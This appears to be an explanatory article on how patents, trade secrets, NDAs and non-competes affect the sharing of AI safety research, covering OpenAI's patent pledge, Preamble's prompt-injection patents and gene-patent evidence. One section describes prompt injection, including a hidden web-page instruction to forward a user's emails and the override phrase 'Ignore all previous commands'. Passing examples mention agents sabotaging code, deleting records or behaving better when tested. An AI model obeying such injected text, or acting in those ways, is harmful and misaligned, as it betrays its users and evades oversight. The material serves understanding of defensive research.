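# Patents, confidentiality agreements and non-competes in AI safety startups, and their effect on sharing safety research

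## The legal tools and the kinds of knowledge they hold back

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities, build software to monitor AI systems as they run, look inside models to learn how they reach their answers, and try training methods that might make models more honest. Universities and government institutes do some of this work, but companies also do a great deal of it and have legal means of controlling their staff's findings.

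An AI safety startup is a young organisation, for profit or not, whose main work is making AI systems safer or testing whether they are safe. It can patent a method, keep it as a trade secret, or have its employees sign contracts that limit what they may say and where they may work next. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), can do the same. Restaurants use the same tools to protect recipes. But if one lab learns how to catch an AI system that is sabotaging its users' code, the public gains when competing labs learn it too, because an accident at any of them may hurt people who never chose to deal with that company. However, a company that gives its results away may never recover the cost of the research.

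### What each tool forbids

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention for a limited time. A government grants it in return for a public account of how the invention works. USPTO, the US patent office, stresses that this is only a right to exclude. The owner can keep others from making, using, selling or importing the invention, but gets no permission to use it and may need a licence from someone with an earlier patent. The term generally runs for 20 years from the filing date, provided the owner pays maintenance fees. A patent binds everyone in the country that granted it, including people who signed no agreement and people who had the same idea independently. It has no force in other countries, so a company that wants wider protection must apply in each.

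A patent leaves knowledge of the invention free to share. The U.S. Code's *§ 112. Specification* requires an application to describe the invention fully enough for a person skilled in the field to make and use it. Patent offices generally publish an application 18 months after filing, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* on trade secrets from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Anyone may then read about the method, teach it or look for its weak points on paper, but the patent owner can stop others from running it. Patents can also delay sharing until an application is filed, because in most countries an inventor who publishes before filing can lose the patent, as the invention no longer counts as new.

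Many companies hold patents that they do not intend to enforce. *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020) describes "defensive patenting", in which a company accumulates patents so that it can countersue anyone who sues it. A company that makes a defensive patent pledge publicly promises to use its patents only against those who sue first.

A trade secret, by contrast, is valuable information that the law protects only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It needs no registration and has no fixed term. WIPO's guide to trade secrets gives the tests that most countries apply: people in the business do not generally know the information, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it so. Because of the last test, a company that lets its staff discuss research results freely with outsiders may lose its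 legal claim to them. Companies therefore use passwords, need-to-know lists and signed agreements partly so that they can show a court they tried to keep the information secret.

Trade secret law forbids people to acquire, use or pass on a secret by dishonest means, such as theft or breach of contract. It binds an employee who leaves with the files, and also the new employer if that employer knew where the files came from or was grossly negligent in not knowing. A person who works out the same thing alone is not bound and is free to publish it, which permanently ends the protection. The U.S. Code (2021) excludes independent derivation and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) from its definition of "improper means", though WIPO notes that a contract can sometimes forbid reverse engineering. Some countries also make an exception for disclosures that reveal wrongdoing.

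Knowledge of what failed can be a trade secret too. WIPO gives the example of a series of unsuccessful attempts to control a medicine's side effects, which a competitor who knew about them could avoid repeating. By the same reasoning, a lab that spends six months on a training technique that fails to make its model more honest owns a secret with some commercial value, and every other lab may spend six months trying the same technique.

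A non-disclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract to keep information confidential. It binds only those who sign it, for as long as its terms provide. Employees in many countries owe their employer confidentiality even without signing one, and WIPO says that this duty generally outlasts the job, at least for a time. An NDA can cover more than trade secret law does, because the parties may agree to keep quiet about matters with no commercial value. The definition in the U.S. *Speak Out Act* (2022) includes clauses against discussing "conduct" or the existence of a settlement. An NDA normally doesn't cover information that is already public.

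A non-disparagement agreement also removes some of that freedom. It is a contract not to criticise a company, even with public or true information, though neutral and favourable statements are still allowed. Someone who has signed one may be able to repeat a figure from a published paper but not to add that the figure shows the company to be careless. A clause without an end date can bind the signer for life. The Speak Out Act stops US courts from enforcing non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses in disputes over sexual assault and sexual harassment, if the parties agreed to the clause before the dispute arose. The act does not cover disagreements about AI safety, and it expressly allows employers to keep protecting trade secrets.

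A non-compete is a clause that bars a departing employee from working for a rival, or starting one, for a set time. It applies whether or not there is any secret to protect. The UK Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) puts the typical length at around six months, with some clauses lasting 24 months. British courts will not enforce a non-compete unless the employer can show that it is reasonable. Other places range from banning non-competes outright to allowing them fairly freely. The department worries that even unenforceable clauses deter people from joining or starting rivals. In a YouGov survey, about half of respondents thought their employer would be likely or very likely to enforce one, and since the loser in court generally pays the winner's costs, few people will want to risk a case. Someone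 bound by a non-compete can still publish, teach, or work for anyone who is not a rival, as long as no duty of confidence prevents it.

Employers who want the same effect with less legal risk can use garden leave, a period in which a departing employee is still paid but may not work for that employer or any other. They can also use publication review, an internal check that can delay, change or block a research paper. No law creates publication review, but a researcher who publishes confidential results without approval is probably breaching a contract.

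### Four kinds of safety knowledge

How much these legal tools matter depends on the kind of knowledge involved. Methods are procedures that others could repeat, such as a test for deception, a training technique, or a program that monitors an AI agent's actions and raises an alarm. Findings describe a particular model, for instance how often it helps with requests for a weapon, or whether it behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Incidents are events such as an agent deleting a customer's records, or nearly doing so. Know-how is what experienced researchers have learned but not written down, including how to tell which odd results are bugs and which deserve another week of work.

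| Tool | Methods | Findings about a model | Incidents | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent | Blocks use, not reading | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Trade secret | Blocks until someone rediscovers it | Blocks if secrecy gives it commercial value | Doubtful, for want of clear commercial value | Blocks memorised facts, not skill |
| NDA | Blocks signers | Blocks signers | Blocks signers | Blocks confidential facts, not skill |
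| Non-disparagement agreement | Little effect | Blocks criticism | Blocks criticism | Little effect |
| Non-compete | Slows the spread to rivals | Slows the spread to rivals | Little effect | Blocks the move to a rival for its term |

Patents cover only inventions, so they don't apply to the finding that a certain model lies under pressure, for example. Others can still study a patented idea. A company may patent the core of a method and keep secret the settings that make it work well, a combination that WIPO describes as common.

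Secrecy is most restrictive for findings about a particular model. The law limits secrecy mainly by allowing independent discovery, which works for methods because a second team with the same general training can often arrive at the same technique. But nobody outside a company can independently discover a fact about a model the company has not released. Once the model is on sale, outsiders can query it and learn a good deal, though they still cannot see its training data or earlier versions.

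Companies keep information about incidents private mainly through contracts. Trade secret law protects information only if it has commercial value because it is secret, and it is not obvious that news of an accident meets that test rather than being merely embarrassing. An NDA can cover the news either way. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and covers comment on an incident that newspapers have already reported.

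The law gives employees the most freedom over know-how, at least on paper. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for criminal trials in the western United States, says that facts an employee has memorised may be trade secrets, but that the "personal skills, talents, or abilities" an employee develops at work are not. A researcher can therefore take judgement to a new employer but not the results of last month's experiments. In practice the two are hard to separate, because much of a researcher's judgement consists of remembered experiments. An employer that wants to keep the skill itself from competitors has to stop the researcher from working for them, which is what a non-compete does.

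The length of a legal restriction should be judged against the pace of the field. Companies replace their models within a year or so, and a finding about one of them may be out of date before a patent office would have published anything. A patent's twenty-year term is therefore effectively permanent, and even a six-month non-compete can cover much of the time in which a researcher's knowledge is useful.

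### Why research is hard to sell

The case for these tools rests on an old problem in economics, which is that research costs a lot to do and very little to copy. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that once information exists, society does best if everyone who can use it pays only the cost of passing it on. At that price, nobody recovers the cost of finding it. If the finder gets property rights and charges for use, research pays, but some people who could have used the result go without, and the better the rights work, the more often this happens. So for Arrow, no level of protection provides both the right incentive to do research and the best use of its results.

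Someone who discovers valuable information cannot simply sell it without protection, because the first buyer can reproduce it and undercut the seller. Buyers also cannot tell what an idea is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it and need not pay. Economists call this second problem Arrow's disclosure paradox. For example, if a five-person startup has a new way of monitoring AI agents, a frontier lab will want to know how it works before signing anything. If the startup explains, the lab's engineers may be able to build their own version in a few weeks, but if it refuses, the lab has only the startup's word that the method is worth buying.

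Each legal tool partly protects an idea that its owner has to disclose to a buyer. A patent holder can explain everything, because the explanation doesn't give the listener the right to use the idea. For trade secrets, WIPO advises the two sides to sign an NDA before the buyer sees the information. But the startup must then detect any breach, pay for a lawsuit and prove what happened inside another company. Arrow doubted that any amount of legal protection could turn information into ordinary property, because using it tends to reveal it and people who change jobs take some of it with them.

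*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the problem and proposes a technical fix. In the model, an inventor could get a fraction α₀ of an idea's value by developing it alone. An investor can take any part of the idea the inventor reveals without paying for it. Every disclosure therefore lowers the inventor's payoff, so the inventor reveals nothing and there is no deal. The fix is to let two AI agents, one for each side, meet inside a sealed area of a computer chip that neither party can read. If the agents agree, the idea and the payment change hands together; otherwise, the system deletes the session. If the two sides split the gains from the deal evenly, the inventor gets (1 + α₀)/2 of the value, so someone who could have realised half of it alone gets three quarters.

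This is theory, and two of the five authors work at an investment firm. It also depends on strong conditions. The agents have to judge the idea correctly, and the hardware is safe only for secrets worth less than a threshold, which rises with the number of chip providers who would have to collude, the chance of catching them and the penalty. Even a perfect version would only help the startup find a paying customer, and the other labs would still not have the method.

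The problem is worse for research whose main use is in further research. Arrow gives the example of someone who discovers that a metal resists high heat. Another inventor hears of this and tests related metals. In principle, that inventor owes something for the discovery, as does anyone who benefits from the later tests, but no workable patent law could trace all those debts. Much AI safety research is valuable mainly because others can build on it, and Arrow expected private firms to underinvest most in that kind of work.

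### A worked example

Suppose a monitoring method costs 10 to develop and is worth 8 to society at each of ten labs. If a startup develops the method and publishes it, the startup earns 6, perhaps from consulting and a better reputation. If the startup keeps the method exclusive, it earns 14 by selling to two labs at 7 each, and the other eight labs go without.

| Outcome | Labs using it | Value to society | Development cost | Net social value | Startup's profit |
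|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developed and published | 10 | 80 | 10 | 70 | −4 |
| Developed and kept exclusive | 2 | 16 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Never developed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The startup's earnings do not enter the net social value, since they only move money from one pocket to another.)

A startup that can only publish its method would lose 4 by developing it, so it does not develop it, and society gets nothing. If the startup can keep the method exclusive, it makes a profit of 4 and society gets 6. The argument for protection is that 6 is better than 0, although it is far less than 70.

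With a grant of 4 from a funder who requires publication, the startup breaks even. That should be enough for a non-profit, or for founders who care more about the method's use than about profit, but an investor would object that secrecy still earns 4 and publishing earns nothing. A grant of 8 raises the profit from publishing to 4, the same as from secrecy. Society then gains 64 compared with the exclusive outcome, or 56 if the funder wastes another 8 on administration.

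Arrow reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. He argued that governments or other bodies outside the profit system would have to finance research for society to have the right amount of it. He also saw that these funders would have to decide how much to spend and on whom before anyone knew the results, and keep recipients efficient without paying them by results.

The example is especially sensitive to the 6 that the startup earns from publishing. If it earned 11 instead, it would make a profit of 1 by publishing, so it would do the research without any protection. But exclusivity would still bring a profit of 4, so a startup that maximizes profit would choose it. Protection would then produce no new research and leave society 64 worse off. Whether a patent or a secret does good or harm therefore depends on whether the research would have happened anyway, which is usually the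 hardest thing to find out.

Publishing may sometimes benefit a company. Calvin and Leung report that Apple's culture of secrecy made it harder to recruit leading machine learning researchers, who wanted to present their work at conferences, and that in 2017 Apple started a research journal and let its staff publish. A lab competing for scarce safety researchers faces similar pressure to publish. A startup with one product and investors to repay may benefit less.

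Many of the documented cases come from frontier labs, which employ many safety researchers, so a good share of safety knowledge is produced under their contracts. Two of these labs also began as startups with safety missions. OpenAI was founded in 2015 as a non-profit with the stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its declared purpose. Large companies are also better documented because they file more patents and have more former employees for journalists to contact, whereas a ten-person startup's NDA rarely becomes public. The scarcity of cases from small startups is therefore only weak evidence that they use these tools less.

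## Patents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AI safety startups

OpenAI and Anthropic apply for few patents. *Inventing AI* (2026), a study by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, counts 27 US applications from OpenAI in 2025 and 7 from Anthropic, compared with 671 AI applications from Google. Worldwide, the figures are 35, 8 and 1,672. OpenAI's count is rising, though. IFI had found fewer than five patents in its name about two years earlier.

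These counts are approximate. Applications are published after an 18-month delay, so nobody outside the companies could have seen all their 2025 filings when IFI published its study in mid-2026. Applicants can also ask the US patent office not to publish their applications, according to *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024), a commentary by the law firm MBHB. Lumenci, a company that sells patent services, counts 61 Anthropic patents in all by September 2025 in its *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with seven applications a year, unless Lumenci included patents that Anthropic bought or counted one invention several times. Even 61 is less than a tenth of the number of AI patent applications Google files in the United States in a year.

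### Why a low count is not a sign of openness

A company in a fast-moving field often loses more than it gains by patenting a training method. The application gives rivals a working description of the method, and few training methods are still current by the time the patent can be enforced. The owner must wait for the patent office to grant it, which can take three to five years according to *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents*, a post on the intellectual property blog IPKat.

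A patent's owner may also never find out who is using the patented method. Companies train models on their own computers, and outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model how it was trained. Copying is easier to detect in a patented phone hinge, because the owner can buy a rival's phone and take it apart. If a startup patented a way of training models to be more honest and a frontier lab used it without paying, the startup would see only that the lab's model had become more honest. It would then have to persuade a court, with very little evidence, to make the lab hand over its training records.

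Many AI companies rely on trade secrets to protect their training data, training settings and model designs, according to Dennis Crouch, a patent law professor. In *The Substance of OpenAI's Patent Pledge?*, he writes that OpenAI probably does the same. The law firm Steptoe lists safety guardrails, along with model weights and training data, among the "crown jewels" that developers may want to protect. It expects secrets to become harder to keep, because competitors are getting better at extracting information from models and the EU's AI Act requires developers to document more.

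A company's patent count says little about how much of its research it shares. IFI found no patents at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, or at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, once said that "patents are for the weak". DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to download, with detailed papers on how it trained them, while xAI has published much less about its methods.

More patents could mean more openness. IPKat argues that patenting goes well with transparency because a patent puts the invention on public record. The gain from OpenAI's patents is modest, however, because applicants do not have to include a model's code, and IPKat found that OpenAI describes its architecture and training only in broad terms.

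### OpenAI's patent pledge

When OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, it promised to share any patents with the world. It had hardly any until after ChatGPT's release in 2022 made it a large commercial company. By August 2024, IPKat had found eleven published patents and applications, nine of them granted. Some had taken only nine or ten months because OpenAI had skipped steps that delay a grant but lengthen protection. According to IPKat, the most obvious explanation for seeking quick grants was that OpenAI wanted to enforce its patents or use them as bargaining chips.

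OpenAI published a defensive patent pledge on 11 October 2024, according to IPWatchdog (2024). The current version, *Our approach to patents* (OpenAI, 2025), is two short paragraphs long, and its last sentence contains nearly all the substance.

OpenAI has promised to "only use our patents defensively" but does not define "defensively". Crouch warns that this leaves the company room to assert its patents aggressively while claiming to keep its promise. OpenAI had not answered a question about what it would count as defensive use when Law360 published *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'*.

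OpenAI's promise holds only "so long as a party does not threaten or assert a claim". This isn't limited to patent claims, so an author who sues over copyright or a supplier who claims payment of an unpaid bill might lose its protection too. A party also must not "initiate a proceeding", which could include complaining to a regulator or asking the patent office to cancel one of OpenAI's patents. It also must not "help someone else in such activities against us", which arguably covers testifying as an expert witness.

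The last and widest exception lets OpenAI use its patents against those who "engage in activities that harm us or our users". MBHB points out that competing with OpenAI or criticising it, even accurately, could count as harming it. Some AI safety startups test OpenAI's models and publish the flaws they find. If such a report drove customers away from OpenAI, the pledge might no longer protect the startup. The startup would be at risk only if its own software infringed an OpenAI patent, but several of those patents cover very general uses of language models. There is no known case of OpenAI using a patent in this way.

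MBHB also argues that the pledge is not binding, because OpenAI signed no contract and received nothing in exchange. OpenAI can withdraw the pledge at any time, and a company that bought the patents would probably not have to honour it. Crouch notes that IBM went further in 2005, when it irrevocably promised not to assert 500 patents against open-source software.

A British case suggests that MBHB's view is too strong. In October 2020 the vaccine maker Moderna pledged not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, and it later sued Pfizer and BioNTech. The Petrie-Flom Center (2024), a health law centre at Harvard, reports that the High Court in London held in July 2024 that the pledge was valid and enforceable. But the court found that it had ended in March 2022, when Moderna replaced it with a narrower one, 14 months before the World Health Organization declared the emergency over.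 A promise on a website can therefore bind a company, at least until the company changes it.

OpenAI's pledge would be harder to rely on than Moderna's. Lenarczyk and Aboy (2025), in *OpenAI’s patent pledge*, apply the Moderna ruling to the pledge and conclude that its broad conditions on other people's behaviour and its lack of dates complicate enforcement. The ruling does not bind US courts, and all the OpenAI patents that IPKat found were American. A US court might still enforce the pledge if another company had reasonably relied on it, but the broad conditions would make it hard for that company to show that its reliance was reasonable.

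The pledge may have more to do with lawsuits against OpenAI than with generosity. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024), lawyers said OpenAI might be preparing for suits from competitors and from firms that own patents only to enforce them. OpenAI's own patents help against competitors, whose products might infringe them, but not against firms that have no products. The University of Tennessee Research Foundation, which manages the university's patents, sued Anthropic in July 2026 over two patents on brain-inspired computing, according to The Next Web's *University of Tennessee sues Anthropic over neural network patents*. In August, Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued OpenAI over five patents on search, recommendation and content generation, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content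 Generation* (2026).

The Tennessee suit could also discourage companies from publishing safety research. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, describe parts of them as neurons and circuits. According to p4sc4l, in *AI's intellectual-property reckoning will not end with training data*, the foundation quotes these descriptions as evidence that Claude works the way the foundation's patents describe. A chatbot wrote that analysis, so it is weak evidence of what the complaint contains. If it is right, lawyers at AI companies have a new reason to object to papers that explain how models work.

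### Patents on safety methods

Preamble, an AI safety and security startup founded in Pittsburgh in 2021, has two patents on defences against prompt injection. In this attack, someone puts instructions into the text that a model reads, and the model follows them instead of its developer's instructions. For example, a web page might contain a hidden instruction for an AI assistant to forward its user's emails.

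In Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026), chief executive Jeremy McHugh writes that in early May 2022 his team found that a phrase such as "Ignore all previous commands" made OpenAI's GPT-3 drop the rules they had set for it. They told OpenAI on 3 May. They decided not to publish their exact methods because the attack was so simple and effective, but they wrote a white paper and applied for patents, filing the first application on 4 May.

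Justia's *Mitigation for prompt injection in A.I. models capable of accepting text input* reproduces the second patent, which the office granted in April 2026. The main claim covers a system that tags each instruction in its input as either trusted, such as one from the developer, or untrusted, such as one in a user's message. The system then removes the untrusted instructions, and the model carries out the rest.

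One narrower claim covers using separate vocabularies for trusted and untrusted text, so that nothing a user types can pass for a trusted command. Another covers penalising the model during training for following an untrusted instruction. The inventors compare part of their approach to a protection that some computers have had since 1961, which marks areas of memory as data so that the machine never runs them as a program.

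Many developers now try to make their models prioritize the developer's instructions over text from users and websites, so a broad patent on the idea could affect much of the industry. Preamble's patent is narrower because its main claim requires the system to remove untrusted instructions, and a product infringes a claim only if it has every feature the claim lists. A lab that leaves untrusted instructions in the input and trains its model to ignore them would have a good argument that it does not infringe.

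The patent explains the method with diagrams and sample code, and Preamble also lists a later research paper on newer attacks and defences. But the patent system was slow to make the method public. Under the usual 18-month rule, the first application would have been published in about November 2023. By McHugh's account, the public had begun to run into the same weakness a year earlier, when ChatGPT came out.

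Preamble uses its patents to sell licences and consulting. Preamble (2024) stressed its exclusive rights to the method when it announced the first patent, and its customer page, *AI Red Teaming & AI Security Consulting*, offers "protection competitors can't match". That claim is a good reason to buy a licence, but if it is true, people who use competitors' products are less safe. There is no known lawsuit over either patent.

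Licence fees may have helped pay for Preamble's later products, but they probably were not needed for the original idea, since the team seems to have found the flaw and designed a defence within days. If Preamble had wanted only to keep the defence free for everyone, it could have published it, which would have stopped anyone from patenting it later. One case cannot show whether such a patent discourages others from building on the method, which economists have studied mainly with gene patents.

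OpenAI has a patent that includes some alignment training, which adjusts a model to behave as people want. The claim quoted by IPKat covers a method in which a language model writes text, edits it after new instructions from the user, and is then trained in further rounds on data such as labelled examples or demonstrations. OpenAI had already published this general approach in January 2022 with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. The patent covers the training only in combination with all the other steps. OpenAI is not known to have enforced it.

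Other owners may have taken safety-related patents to court. The French company KeeeX sued OpenAI at Europe's Unified Patent Court, and the dispute may affect safeguards against misinformation, according to Pascal's *The KeeeX v. OpenAI lawsuit is more than a technical legal matter*, which was also written by a chatbot.

### What makes a safety method patentable

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematics. This can make AI inventions hard to patent, because training a model consists of adjusting numbers according to a formula. In September 2025 the patent office took a more favorable view of such inventions in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a case about a Google DeepMind patent application.

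DeepMind's application deals with catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Its method protects the internal values that matter for one task while the model trains on another. DeepMind researchers also published a paper on this problem in 2017, so the application did not stop them from sharing their work. An appeal board within the patent office had rejected the application as abstract. John Squires, who had become the office's director days earlier, convened and sat on a rarely used review panel, which overturned the rejection. In his decision, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *USPTO Director Signals Support for AI Patent Eligibility*, he warned against "categorically excluding AI innovations".

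*Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) explains the panel's reasoning to patent examiners. The panel agreed that the claim contained mathematics, but found that the claim as a whole used the mathematics to improve a technology, because the model itself worked better. It kept its old skills, and the system needed less storage and became simpler. An applicant therefore has to describe the improvement in enough detail for a specialist to recognise it, and the claim has to include the steps that produce it.

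Many safety methods should meet this standard. A training technique that makes a model less likely to deceive its users improves the model, much as preventing forgetting does. Guardrails and monitoring software resemble inventions that courts accepted years ago. Kim's examples include virus scanning and detecting suspicious network activity. Tests of a model are less certain to qualify, because an examiner might well decide that asking a model a set of questions and scoring its answers is an abstract idea.

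The patent office has since applied the decision widely. It made *Desjardins* a precedent on 4 November 2025, according to USPTO's *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025), and Kim's instructions to examiners followed a month later. The appeal board has relied on *Desjardins* in other cases, including *Ex parte Carmody*, which was about business methods, according to Fish & Richardson. Bloomberg Government's commentary *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* calls *Desjardins* a cornerstone of current practice.

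The decision still did not give DeepMind its patent, because the panel left in place a separate rejection of the claims as obvious, as Barnes & Thornburg point out. The patent office also does not have the last word on what is abstract. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) describes a possible conflict between the decision and *Recentive*, a 2025 ruling by the Federal Circuit, which hears US patent appeals. In *Recentive*, the court held that using ordinary machine learning on a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. A startup might therefore get a patent on a guardrail, use it to attract investors, and then have a court invalidate it the first time the startup sues to enforce it.

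### Patenting dangerous techniques to slow their use

Some people who worry about AI risk have suggested using patents to hold back dangerous technology. An activist group would invent a dangerous technique before anyone else, patent it, refuse to license it and sue anyone who used it. A US applicant does not have to build the invention, which would keep costs down. AI companies could not countersue for infringement, because the group would have no products.

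To get a patent, the group would have to publish instructions for the thing it feared. Keeping quiet would delay it for longer than a patent would if nobody else was close to the idea. If others were about to find it, publication would do less harm, but they might publish first, and then the group could not get a patent.

A US patent would not stop a company in China from using the technique there, and an American company could move the work abroad. Even within the United States, the group would struggle, as a startup would, to prove what happened inside a training run. It would also have to wait for the grant, which took 29 months for Preamble's first patent and nine months for OpenAI's fastest. The 20-year limit matters less, but if a technique is still dangerous when the patent expires, anyone may use the published instructions.

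Winning in court might not stop a lab from using the patented technique. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court ruled that judges should not automatically order infringers to stop. They must consider, among other things, whether money would be adequate compensation and how an order would affect the public interest. Patent owners who make no products often get only a royalty, which a frontier lab could pay. The activists could argue that the public interest requires a ban, but they would have to convince a judge that the technique is dangerous, which may be no easier than convincing a regulator.

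A campaign of this kind could also backfire. AI companies might respond by building larger patent portfolios, as other technology companies did when they faced frequent lawsuits, and the patents would require them to publish techniques they now keep secret. If those techniques made models more powerful, the campaign would speed up the AI development that the activists wanted to slow.

The proposal is most likely to work for a harmful feature that outsiders can see in the finished product, that other companies would soon invent anyway, and that depends on American customers. An example might be an AI companion that pressures lonely users not to log off. A patent could delay such a feature in the United States for some years if a court were willing to order companies to remove it.

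## Gene patents and secrecy orders: evidence on later research

No one seems to have measured how patents or secrecy affect later research on any AI safety method. The best evidence comes from genetics and from inventions that the US government kept secret during the Second World War.

It is hard to measure how protecting a discovery affects follow-on research, the later work by others that builds on it, because companies tend to protect their most promising discoveries. Those discoveries would attract more follow-on research anyway, so comparing them with unprotected ones can make protection look harmless or even helpful. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which a change in law or circumstance affects some discoveries but not other, similar ones.

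### Celera's genes

In the late 1990s two groups raced to sequence the human genome, or work out the order of the chemical letters in human DNA. The publicly funded Human Genome Project posted its data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, sequenced from 1999 to 2001, when it released a draft containing 1,682 genes the public project had not yet sequenced. The public project sequenced those genes itself in 2002 and 2003, which put them in the public domain.

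Until then, Celera protected the sequences by contract. Anyone could look at them after agreeing not to pass them on or use them commercially. Academics could use them for non-commercial research and publish the results, but a company that wanted to sell a product based on a sequence had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the data, although they knew it would be free by 2003.

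In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2010) compared Celera's genes with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the average Celera gene had 1.2 publications on its links to diseases and other traits, versus 2.1 for the others. About 3% of Celera's genes were used in a diagnostic test, versus 5.4% of the others.

Part of this gap arose because the public project had targeted genes of known medical importance first, leaving Celera with less promising ones. After adjusting for this, Williams estimates a loss of roughly 20 to 30% in both diagnostic tests and research.

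Her cleanest test compares only Celera's genes with one another. The public project re-sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the remaining 635 in 2003, and the amount of earlier research on a gene does not predict the year it was re-sequenced. Once both groups were free of Celera's terms, scientists published about equally often on each. But the share of genes with a known link to a trait stayed about a year behind in the 2003 group, and it had still not caught up several years later. The extra year under Celera's terms seems to have permanently set back research on those genes by about a year.

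This effect is surprising because the terms were so generous to academics. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. To get a licence, a company had to describe its idea to Celera, which developed its own products and might copy the idea. Companies also seem to have signed most licences after spending their research money, when Celera could ask for more.

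Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case total research fell by less than the estimates suggest. The results also don't show that the world would have been better off without Celera. The Human Genome Project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If Celera's competition was the reason, the benefit of getting the whole genome two years early could easily outweigh the harm of a delay of a year or two on 6% of the genes. Williams suggests that a lump-sum payment to Celera in return for free access might have kept the benefit without the delay.

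### Gene patents

Nine years later, Sampat and Williams (2019) studied actual gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* and got a different answer. They matched the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful US patent applications to later research and commercial investment. They found that patented genes had looked more valuable even before anyone patented them, so comparing them with all other genes would be misleading.

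Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in rejected ones. They also compared applications assigned to more and less lenient examiners, since that assignment makes a grant partly a matter of luck. Both methods showed that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on research or products.

*Do patents stifle cumulative innovation?* (2014), a Digitopoly blog post on an early version of the study, contrasts it with earlier work that had suggested losses of about 30%. The post says the earlier studies, including one by Williams, measured only intermediate steps such as citations. But Williams had also counted diagnostic tests in the Celera study, so better measurement of final products can't explain the disagreement.

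A more likely explanation is that Celera, unlike a patent owner, controlled access to its data. Researchers had to accept Celera's terms before they could see a sequence. Patent applications made the sequences public whether or not the patent office granted them, so Sampat and Williams tested only the effect of the right to exclude others. An academic could read a patented sequence and start work without asking anyone, and a patent owner had little to gain from suing a university lab that sold nothing. This explanation fits surveys that Williams cites, which suggest that academic biomedical researchers change their projects when they cannot get materials, data or software.

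Neither study tested this explanation directly, and Celera was also applying for patents on its genes, which may have added to researchers' caution. A few patents could also have done real damage even if the average effect was near zero. Applications take years to decide, so some companies may have avoided a gene while its application was pending, even if the office later rejected the application. The comparison would miss that loss because it would affect both groups.

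### Papers whose findings became patents

Scientists often both publish and patent a discovery. Murray and Stern (2005), in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?*, studied 340 papers published in *Nature Biotechnology* between 1997 and 1999. The US patent office granted patents on the findings of 169 of them, on average 37.5 months after publication. Other scientists could therefore build on these discoveries for about three years, on average, before a patent was in force.

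After a patent was granted, citations to the paper fell by 9 to 17% compared with the trend for unpatented papers in the same journal. The drop seemed to grow to more than 25% after four years, although the figures for single years are imprecise. It was concentrated among papers with no authors from private companies. Murray and Stern suggest that readers already assume a company will patent its work, so they learn something new from the grant only when the authors come from universities or government.

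Citations can fall without a fall in research, because a scientist who worries about a patent might use the finding but cite a different paper. The patented papers might also have gone out of date faster for an unrelated reason. Murray and Stern checked for this by comparing patented papers only with one another, using differences in how long each patent took to be granted, and found a similar drop.

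Noonan (2009), a patent lawyer, accused Murray and Stern of announcing their "prejudices" in the abstract, but that accusation does not affect their data. He also said an opponent of gene patents had overstated Murray and Stern's results. That criticism is fairer, because they themselves call the effect modest.

Contracts may explain some of the difference from the later gene study. In a separate chapter, Murray and Stern argue that patents may affect science indirectly, through material transfer agreements, the contracts a lab signs before another lab sends it samples. Their best-known example is the Oncomouse, a mouse that Harvard scientists engineered to develop cancer. DuPont, which held the exclusive licence to the patent, demanded rights in discoveries that other scientists made with the mouse and wanted to review their publications.

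Williams describes a related study of engineered mice that DuPont controlled. Even scientists who could read everything about the mice needed the animals themselves, and DuPont could attach conditions to them. When the restrictions ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to papers on other mice.

### Wartime secrecy orders

A 1940 law let the US patent office suspend patent applications and order the applicants to keep their inventions secret. During the Second World War, the office issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications, for inventions such as radar, codes and synthetic rubber. Breaking an order could mean two years in prison. The government cancelled nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

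*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) could not measure the effect of secrecy by simply comparing secret patents with others, because the patent office had chosen unusually important inventions for secrecy. Instead, it used differences in how long secrecy lasted. A secret application from 1940 or 1941 typically waited about two and a half extra years for its patent, while one from 1945 waited hardly any longer than usual. Gross measured the difference between secret patents and ordinary patents of the same type and year, then compared that difference between the early and late years.

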